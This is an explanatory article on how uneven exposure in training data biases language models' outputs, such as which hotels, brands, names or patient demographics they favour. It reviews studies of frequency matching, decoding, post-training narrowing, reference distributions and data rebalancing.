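# How over-representation in training data biases AI models, and how rebalancing the data has been tested

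## How the make-up of training data reaches a model's answers

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from its training data, a very large collection of writing that developers gather mainly from the web. Image generators learn similarly from pictures and their captions. These collections cover some subjects much more than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes facts in web text as following a power law, in which a small fraction appear very often and most appear rarely. Little-known people and organisations, local histories and smaller languages are among the subjects that appear rarely.

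Exposure is the number of times a name, group, product or place appears in the training data. A model has a representation bias if its outputs present one of these more often, or more favourably, than some stated standard. Researchers who suspect that uneven exposure causes such a bias have tried rebalancing, which means changing the effective make-up of the data by sampling some examples more often, giving some more weight, removing some or adding new ones. Whether this works depends on what happens between collecting the data and producing an answer.

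### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable.

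*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents how training data was assembled for a family of fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual writing. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material were synthetic, or generated by software. The team chose the proportions it predicted would give the best scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, which resulted in a web-heavy mix. How often something appears in a corpus therefore depends partly on the web and partly on developers' decisions, which they may make for reasons unrelated to who or what the text mentions.

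A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, with the same next-token objective as before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of "mid-training" on more specialised material, and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than 1 per cent of the total.

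### Why prediction copies frequencies

Suppose that a corpus contains many passages in which somebody recommends a hotel in the same town. Of these, 60 per cent name Hotel A, 30 per cent Hotel B and 10 per cent Hotel C. The model has to put a probability on each name before the next word arrives. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the name that really followed, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The average penalty over the corpus, or cross-entropy, is

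−(0.6 ln *a* + 0.3 ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the model's probabilities for the three hotels. Equal thirds give a penalty of 1.10. A lopsided 90, 8 and 2 per cent gives 1.21. Copying the corpus gives 0.90, and no other choice goes lower.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. Any training that lowers cross-entropy therefore brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in its data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also treat pretraining as estimating the distribution of text, but add that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. The relevant frequencies are those of the words that follow similar text. If travel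 blogs favour Hotel A and business forums favour Hotel B, a model will tend to answer B when a question is worded like a forum post.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested frequency matching by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Exact matching would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct one received 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, depending on model size, and 46.7 to 49.3 per cent among pairs of equal length. When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. Frequency is therefore a good first approximation, but an answer that fits a learnable pattern can receive more probability than its frequency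 predicts. One other false rule also received less probability than the correct solution, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. His main models had at most 86 million parameters, against 375 billion for the largest K2-Horizon model, and hotel recommendations do not have right answers in the way mathematical problems do.

The approximation is worst for rare facts. As Badhe and colleagues explain, a fact's average effect on the parameters is proportional to its frequency. Later training on common facts easily overwrites the occasional effect of a rare one. Hotel C, with a tenth of the recommendations, appears often enough to avoid this, but a guesthouse mentioned twice in the whole corpus may leave no usable trace.

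### From probabilities to a single answer

Once a model has learned probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the three hotels, the software that runs it must choose which one to name, a step called decoding. If the software samples, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities, then over many requests each hotel's share of the answers will match its share of the corpus. If it uses greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely option, so Hotel A is named in 100 per cent of the answers although it has a 60 per cent share of the text.

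A setting called temperature, *T*, lies between these. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a stick cut into pieces, where a low temperature enlarges the large pieces and shrinks the small ones before the throw. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. At a temperature of 2, the three hotels would get about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. Many systems also remove the least likely options. A rule that keeps only the top 90 per cent of the probability removes Hotel C and leaves A and B with 67 and 33 per cent.

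A model amplifies a skew when its outputs are more skewed than the distribution they are compared with. Greedy decoding and any temperature below 1 amplify skews relative to the training data, but the size of the effect varies. It was small in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), where the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its stories a female protagonist 78.6 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 81.7 per cent under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always returns the same story for the same prompt, so the 81.7 per cent must be an average over different prompts. For most of them, the model was probably already close to certain of the protagonist's gender at temperature 1, so greedy decoding changed little.

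### What post-training changes

That near-certainty often comes from post-training. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the answers that earn slightly more reward, regardless of how often they appear in the data. They expect much the same effect from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a standard formula that shows how this could affect the hotels. Under such training, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* sets the penalty for straying from the old model. The paper also cites evidence that human raters favour answers to which the pretrained model already gives high probability, even among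 equally correct ones. If, for illustration, this preference adds a reward of *β* times the logarithm of the old probability, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones, which again gives 78, 20 and 2 per cent. This time the sharpening is in the model itself, so sampling at temperature 1 does not undo it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured a narrowing of this kind in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to pick one of two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and it gave the first option every time. When the target was 50, 30 and 20 per cent for three options, it gave them 98, 2 and 1 per cent of the time. Yet it could describe the requested distributions almost perfectly when asked for the percentages in one reply. They also tested OLMo-2, an open model with a published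 version for each stage of training, and measured the total variation distance between target and output (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap). The distance rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Further training on ordinary text and code had no such effect on another model.

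The prompts in these tests stated the target shares, so the tests measure how well a model follows a given distribution and provide less evidence about skews inherited from its training data. Still, a model that turns an explicit 70/30 split into 100/0 is unlikely to distort a 60/30/10 split implicit in its training data any less.

Post-training data can also introduce its own skew. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning pulls models towards the narrower range of the fine-tuning examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

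Fine-tuning on human answers can reduce this narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on real answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. They also prove that the gap between the model's repetition rate and the human rate cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution of answers and the model's. A model that closely matches the human distribution must therefore repeat answers at nearly the human rate.

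If a chatbot names Hotel A in 98 replies out of 100, that is therefore weak evidence about Hotel A's share of the pretraining data. The result could come from a 60 per cent share or from a few thousand examples in post-training.

### Biased compared with what?

Calling the hotel answers biased requires a reference distribution, which is a set of shares to compare them with. In this example, the hotels' market shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points higher Hotel A's share of the answers is than its share in each of three references.

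| Decoding | Hotel A's share of answers | Excess over training data (60%) | Excess over market share (40%) | Excess over equal share (33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 0 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 78% | 18 | 38 | 45 |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 40 | 60 | 66.7 |

The same model with the same settings matches its training data in the first row but is heavily skewed when compared with equal shares. Neither equal shares nor market shares are a neutral reference. Using equal shares means treating a guesthouse and a 500-room hotel alike. Using market shares means accepting past bookings as the right standard, although earlier recommendations may have influenced those bookings.

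Choosing a baseline is harder when the outputs describe people. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six leading language models each invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 per cent of the characters were women. This is more than women's share of such posts (33.0 per cent), their share of the resident population (49.8 per cent) and an equal share (50 per cent). But a model that produced 40 per cent women would over-represent them relative to actual chief executives and under-represent them relative to the population, and its outputs alone would not show which baseline to use.

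Zheng and colleagues separate a reference, which describes the make-up of a population, from a target, which someone adopts as the standard for a particular use and has to defend. For invented characters in a present-day setting, they argue for population shares as the target. They reject workforce shares for this use because those partly reflect discrimination and barriers to entry, but would accept them for simulating the actual workforce. Their choice depends on the premise that every resident counts equally, which a critic could reject. Replacing the population target with equal shares changed the measured divergence by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 51,840 generated characters in 12 places and six roles.

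### The rebalancing weight

Correcting the data to match a chosen target means giving each example a weight equal to its group's target share divided by that group's observed share.

| | Share of corpus | Weight for equal shares | Weight for market shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 60% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Hotel B | 30% | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Hotel C | 10% | 3.33 | 2.50 |

In reweighting, the developer keeps every passage and multiplies its penalty by its weight. In resampling, the weight determines how often training draws the passage. Either way, the original share times the weight equals the target share, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target shares, and training should move them there.

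Reweighting reduces the effective sample size because it relies more heavily on a few passages, such as those about Hotel C, which have a weight of 3.33. By the usual formula, 1,000 recommendations with the equal-share weights carry about as much information as 600 unweighted ones; with the market-share weights, the figure is about 770. Badhe and colleagues warn that heavy weights on rare material can damage what a model has learned about common material, and that drawing rare examples more often raises the risk that the model will repeat them word for word, including any private details.

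The weights also do not change decoding. A model that has learned the exact market shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent still recommends Hotel A to everyone under greedy decoding. The formula also requires the observed share, which outsiders can count only if the developer releases the data.

### What "over-represented" can mean

So far each mention has been a recommendation. Mentions in real text are more varied, and people who say that a corpus over-represents something may be objecting to quite different things.

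Over-representation may simply mean more mentions in the training data. Researchers have measured whether the number of mentions correlates with a model's judgments of names.

People who say that Hotel A is over-represented in training data may mean that its mentions are more favourable than those of other hotels. Frequent mentions aren't always favourable. Hotel A could be mentioned most often because of a food-poisoning scandal, and that exposure would hardly help it. Randomly sampling fewer passages about Hotel A would reduce the number of mentions but leave the ratio of praise to complaint about the same. To change that ratio, a developer has to weight passages according to whether they praise or criticise the hotel.

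Or they may mean that the mentions cluster around one role. Suppose Hotels D and E have 50 recommendations each, so their exposure is equal, but 45 of Hotel D's concern business trips and five concern family holidays, while Hotel E's split is the reverse. A model that matches frequencies will answer a question about business trips with Hotel D nine times out of ten. This is association bias, and among people it often involves gender and occupation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an English–German corpus in which "der Ingenieur", the male engineer, was 75 times as common as "die Ingenieurin". A translation system trained on such text will tend to translate an engineer of unstated sex as a man. To correct this, any added sentences would have to be about women engineers, not just women in general.

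### Who is harmed, and how

Researchers usually classify the resulting harms by what the affected people lose. *Back to the Communities* (2025), following Shelby and colleagues, defines representational harms by how a system portrays a community or fails to portray it. One example is an image generator that never shows a woman as an engineer. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) insist on separating a system's behaviour from its effect in the world, and use the word harm only for the effect. On that view, a skewed set of pictures is evidence of a possible harm, and someone still has to show how it affects people.

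Allocative harms concern jobs, customers, welfare and other resources. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides them into lost opportunity and economic loss. Hotel C suffers an allocative harm if travellers book through an assistant that never mentions it, even if every traveller is happy with Hotel A.

Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups, whose members then put in extra effort or get less out of it. Low exposure in the training data contributes most directly to this kind of harm, because the model has less to learn from. Earlier work that Kalai and colleagues extend gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. Such errors are more likely to affect people who are rarely written about. Badhe and colleagues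 report the same pattern for whole cultures, with high accuracy on questions about everyday life in the United States and much lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

These categories overlap, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds no agreement on a complete list. The categories matter when choosing a remedy, because representing groups equally in a model's output may correct how they are portrayed without making the model more accurate for a small group.

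### Where a developer can intervene

Before training starts, a developer can resample, remove or add passages in the data. The developer can also change the training objective so that it counts errors on some groups more heavily or concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. In post-training, a developer can fine-tune on answers that already have the desired spread. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. Most of the models then followed requested distributions much more closely, though some lost skill in arithmetic. At the prompt, Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user of an image generator set target proportions, and software then rewrites "a doctor" into variants in those proportions. Finally, a developer can change the decoding settings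 or check and correct the output. Yang and colleagues consider checking and correcting effective for some biases, but slow and dependent on external sources.

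## Do models rank names by how often they appeared in training?

Rebalancing training data is only worthwhile if a model's answers depend on how often things appear in that data. One way to test this is to count how often various names occur and see whether the model favours the most frequent ones. Outsiders can do this for the Olmo models because the Allen Institute publishes their training data.

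### Counting 2,000 names

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the Olmo 3 models' training data, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens, or about 27 terabytes of text. They drew 5,000 random entries from Wikidata, a public database, for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, artworks and products. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how often each entry's name and remaining aliases appeared in the data.

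Within each type, they kept only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names, 2,000 in all. They limited the sample because comparing every name with every other name of its type would have taken about 750 million prompts for the full set, compared with about 4.8 million for this one.

Two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, then judged how popular each name was. In the direct method, the model scored each name from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, the model chose the more popular of two names and gave a brief reason, and the researchers took the majority choice from three attempts.

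The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the pairwise choices into a ranking. The model gives each name a positive strength and assumes that a name with strength *a* beats a name with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, a name of strength 3 should beat a name of strength 1 three times out of four. Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, and sorting the names by strength gives the ranking.

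To compare rankings, the study used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the names. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of names and *d* is the difference between a name's two ranks. If two rankings of four names differ only in swapping the top two, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

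The outside measure of popularity is each name's Wikipedia pageviews from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training data ends. The table gives the correlation of each measure with exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Measure compared with exposure | All names | Most mentioned | Least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| Pairwise choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
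| Direct scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| Pairwise choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| Direct scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure largely explains the models' popularity judgments, and that these judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The averages don't show how much the results differ between types of name. Among the least mentioned names, the correlation for the larger model's pairwise choices was 0.481 for products and 0.137 for people.

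### What the correlations leave open

The overall correlations look strong partly because of how the researchers chose the sample. They dropped the middle 92 per cent of names and combined the two extremes. A model that could tell the 200 famous people from the 200 obscure ones, but ordered the names within each group at random, would still have an expected correlation with exposure of 0.75. This is because the ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333, and the gap between the two groups' average ranks accounts for 10,000 of it. A correlation of 0.795 may therefore reflect little more than the ability to separate the two groups.

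The correlations within each group avoid this problem, and they are much lower. They may be too low, since correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers a narrow range. Neither set of figures gives the correlation for ordinary names. The direct method needs only three prompts per name, so the researchers could have run it on all 25,000.

A bigger problem is that the study does not show that the models follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia pageviews. Every figure in the table is a correlation with exposure, and the study does not report the correlation between the models' choices and pageviews. If exposure correlates at 0.795 with the choices and at 0.755 with pageviews, the correlation between choices and pageviews could be anything from 0.20 to almost 1, so the models' rankings could be nearly identical to the Wikipedia rankings. A better test would use names for which the two measures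 disagree, such as a product that many web pages mention but few people look up.

Even a complete set of correlations would not show that exposure causes the judgments. People write more about famous things, so a model that learned about fame another way, such as from sentences about sales or awards, would also produce rankings that correlate with exposure. The counts also leave out post-training data, although the tested models had been post-trained.

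Popularity bias is a tendency to favour well-known items over comparable lesser-known ones. A model asked which of two singers is more popular should name the better-known one, and doing so is not unfair treatment. It would show popularity bias if it also named that singer when asked who sings better, with no other reason for the choice. Recommending a brand, or choosing a country when the user names none, is closer to this second case.

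### Changing the frequencies on purpose

Researchers can establish whether the frequency of names in training data causes a model to rank them differently by changing that frequency and training models on the altered data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the training data for OLMo-2 mentions France about three times as often. A model that assumes the country mentioned more often is larger will answer France. This shortcut often gives the right answer because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62).

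The researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch, making two passes over about a billion tokens of ordinary text. Models of this size did not learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so most of the training mixtures also included synthetic sentences with correct comparisons. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 200 training steps and tested each copy on every pair of countries, in both orders.

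For each saved copy, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical formula that predicts a choice between two options. It predicted the model's answers from three things: which country the training text had mentioned more often so far, which one came first in the question, and which one is actually larger. They then left out each in turn. If leaving out frequency made the predictions much worse, the model's answers at that point in training depended heavily on frequency.

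Frequency mattered most at the first saved copy, after 200 steps, and its effect had faded by about step 1,000 of 7,560. The models then tended to pick whichever country the question mentioned first, or whichever it mentioned last. Whether they got beyond this depended on how much of the training data consisted of synthetic sentences. With none or 0.01 per cent, they never learned to compare areas. With 0.1 per cent, they learned to do so at around step 2,500, and with 1 per cent, they learned within the first 1,000 steps without first choosing by position.

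The researchers also evened out how often different names appeared. The most mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned one in the unaltered mixture, but only 11 times as often in the most even mixture. The models' early reliance on frequency became much weaker when the ordinary text was even, and nearly vanished when the synthetic sentences were even too. The models also learned the correct method soonest on the most even mixture. The results differed slightly for questions about people's birth years, where the evenness of the synthetic sentences mattered more.

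This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, and it is also a small test of rebalancing. One important weakness is that the researchers had to change the text's subject matter to even out the mentions, with less about American politics and more about topics such as fruit in Madagascar. That change may have had effects of its own.

The shortcut weakened, but late in training the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the country mentioned more often.

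Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models, which had learned from ordinary pretraining data with no added comparisons. They tested the largest, with 32 billion parameters, on nine kinds of comparison, such as the populations of American states and the release years of films, each phrased in two opposite ways. At the earliest public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was evidently picking familiar names whatever the question. By the end of pretraining, after 5 trillion tokens, it chose the larger country about 85 per cent of the time. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The researchers did not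 change the data for any of these OLMo-2 models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

Finished models still favour better-known names to some extent. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on comparisons between rivers, buildings, cities and other things. The better-known item was the right answer to exactly half the questions. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer those questions correctly, so a model that got 60 per cent right on the other half would get 66 to 75 per cent right on these. Models often chose the wrong item even though they could state the correct lengths or heights when asked separately. Asking them to reason step by step made them use their own figures more consistently. The order of the two names had a larger effect than fame. The paper measured fame by page views, so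 its results cannot separate how often a name appeared in training from how popular it is in the world.

### Rare facts

Earlier research on exposure mostly measured models' accuracy rather than which names they prefer. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurred in the Pile, its public training dataset. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common. With two worked examples in the prompt, its multiplication accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, where the model was much more accurate overall. Small and round numbers are both more common and easier to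 multiply, so frequency may not account for the whole gap.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested language models on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of the questions with about 10 such documents and over 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. The counts were rough, because only about 60 per cent of the documents in a sample that the researchers read contained relevant information.

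People who answered a similar set of questions with the source text in front of them did best on those about rare things, so these questions are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time leaving out all documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. This suggests that the documents had produced the correct answers.

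Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models to estimate that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over two million times the size of the largest K2-Horizon model. They considered letting a model look up relevant text more promising, and this helped most on questions with few relevant documents.

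More recent models have done better than that forecast suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between storing a fact and being able to recall it. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed fifth.

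The effect of popularity was much larger when the model had to answer without the passage. Without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. With reasoning, the gap narrowed from about 21 points to 12.5. Page views are a rough proxy for the number of training documents, and facts with no Wikipedia page may be much harder. Still, in the strongest models, low exposure now seems to hinder recall more than storage. That matters for recommendations, because a request for a good hotel gives the model no passage to help it recall a little-known one.

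Exposure in training still matters more in small models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with common answers as on questions with rare ones.

The name used in a question also affects whether a model answers correctly. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on the same questions using different names for the same subject. One model identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, his pseudonym, as an actor. Accuracy depended on how often the particular name appeared and how often the subject appeared under all its names. Adding up aliases, as Mozafari and colleagues did, therefore captures the second effect but can overstate a model's familiarity with any one name.

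### Diseases and groups of people

In medicine, a skew in the training data could affect what a model assumes about a patient. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile. They also measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences such as one stating that patients with a disease are usually Black. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the resulting rankings of the groups with official US figures.

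White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases, and men were the most frequently mentioned gender for 59. In the official figures, Indigenous people often had the highest rates. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For models trained only on the Pile, the correlation with real disease rates was close to zero, while the correlation with the Pile's own counts was usually higher, especially for gender.

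Even so, the counts were a poor guide to the models' rankings by race. The group ranked first by the models generally differed from the group ranked first in the Pile. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the Pile for 86 diseases, whereas the models nearly always ranked Hispanic people second from last. The counts are also doubtful because the software could not distinguish "white" describing a person from "white" in "white blood cells".

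The official figures may also be the wrong reference distribution. They give the rate of a disease within each group, but whether a sentence about the usual patient is accurate depends on each group's share of all patients. A small group can have the highest rate and still make up few of the patients. A model that gives a high probability to "usually white" may therefore be right about the patients and still score badly against the rates.

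Word counts also failed to predict a model's bias in a study of hospital notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested a 2019 model that fills in missing words. The word "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. In 21 of 32 statistically significant results, the model's skew ran in the opposite direction to the counts. Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates these biases itself. But chance alone would produce 16 opposite results on average, so 21 may mean only that the counts do not predict the skew. The counts cover all the words in a patient's notes, while the model learns associations with race mainly from words near a mention of race. The model was also trained on general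 text before it was trained on hospital notes.

Later tests have compared the patients that models invent with real patients. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90 per cent of the heart-failure patients invented by GPT-4 were men, compared with about half of real patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* covers 36,000 cases written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. Across 18 conditions, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44 per cent relative to US statistics, and DeepSeek-R1 by a median of 31 per cent. Both models typically under-represented white patients.

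The skew towards men is in the same direction as the Pile's counts, but the skew towards Black patients is in the opposite direction. This may be because medical writers mention race more often when they consider it relevant to the disease, so a model learns to associate certain diseases with Black patients even though white patients appear more often overall. OpenAI and DeepSeek have not published the training data for these models, so outsiders cannot check this.

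## Which brands chatbots recommend

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a good running shoe gets a few names instead of a page of links, so even a slight preference for one brand could affect many purchases. Some researchers have studied these preferences by asking chatbots ordinary shopping questions and counting the brands in the answers. Others have presented models with identical products under different brand names to isolate the effect of the name.

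### How ChoiceEval counts recommendations

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, counted brands with a method they call ChoiceEval. They started from nine kinds of user drawn from consumer research, such as people on a budget and people who care most about convenience. GPT-4o adapted each kind of user to ten topics and wrote 23 questions for each combination, or 207 per topic and 2,070 in all. The researchers checked the questions by hand.

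In March 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 the questions in English, from Sweden, starting a new chat each time. GPT-4o then listed five recommendations from each answer, repeating this five times, and the researchers kept the five most frequent names. A person merged variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". A reviewer checked the lists for 15 questions per topic and found them all correct.

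A model's favourite is the name that appears in its top five for the most questions, and the inclusion rate is the share of questions for which it appears there. GPT-4o put Marriott in its top five for about 160 of the 207 hotel questions, an inclusion rate of 77.2 per cent.

| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
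| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Telecommunications | T-Mobile, 93.2% | Verizon, 88.0% | Verizon, 85.5% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85.3% | Lenovo, 69.9% | Dell, 82.1% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100% |
| Travel destinations | US, 49.2% | US, 32.6% | US, 32.3% |
| Universities | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 84.6% | Stanford, 48.3% |
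| Weekend getaway cities | Portland, 28.0% | Asheville, 30.6% | Paris, 51.2% |
| Wine regions (country) | US, 86.1% | France, 90.4% | France, 100% |

Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the models have stable preferences regardless of what the user wants. The rates are weaker evidence of this than they look, because they depend on how many candidates a topic has. Few companies make well-known smartphones, so a list of five will nearly always include Samsung. There are thousands of possible getaway cities, and the favourites of GPT-4o and Gemini appeared in less than a third of those lists.

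### American names, compared with what?

The second measure compares regions, using the location of each company's headquarters. For each model, topic and kind of user, it is

ln((US mentions + 0.5) / (European mentions + 0.5))

where the 0.5 prevents division by zero. The researchers averaged the result over the nine kinds of user and made the same comparison between the United States and Asia. Zero means equal numbers of mentions, and a negative value means fewer American ones. For hotel chains, GPT-4o scored 1.17 against Europe. Since *e* to the power 1.17 is about 3.2, it typically mentioned 3.2 American chains for each European one. The next table converts the other scores in the same way.

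| US mentions for each mention of | Europe, GPT-4o | Europe, DeepSeek-V3 | Asia, GPT-4o | Asia, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 3.3 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Laptops | 143 | 56 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Telecommunications | 3.8 | 4.8 | 140 | 23 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 13 | 143 | 140 |
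| Weekend getaway cities | 5.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o favoured American names over European ones in all eight topics, and over Asian ones in every topic except smartphones. Gemini's results were similar, except that it mentioned American and Asian brands about equally often for both laptops and smartphones. DeepSeek-V3 usually favoured American names less, and it named about 2.7 European getaway cities for each American one. But it had the strongest preference of the three models for American over Asian running shoes.

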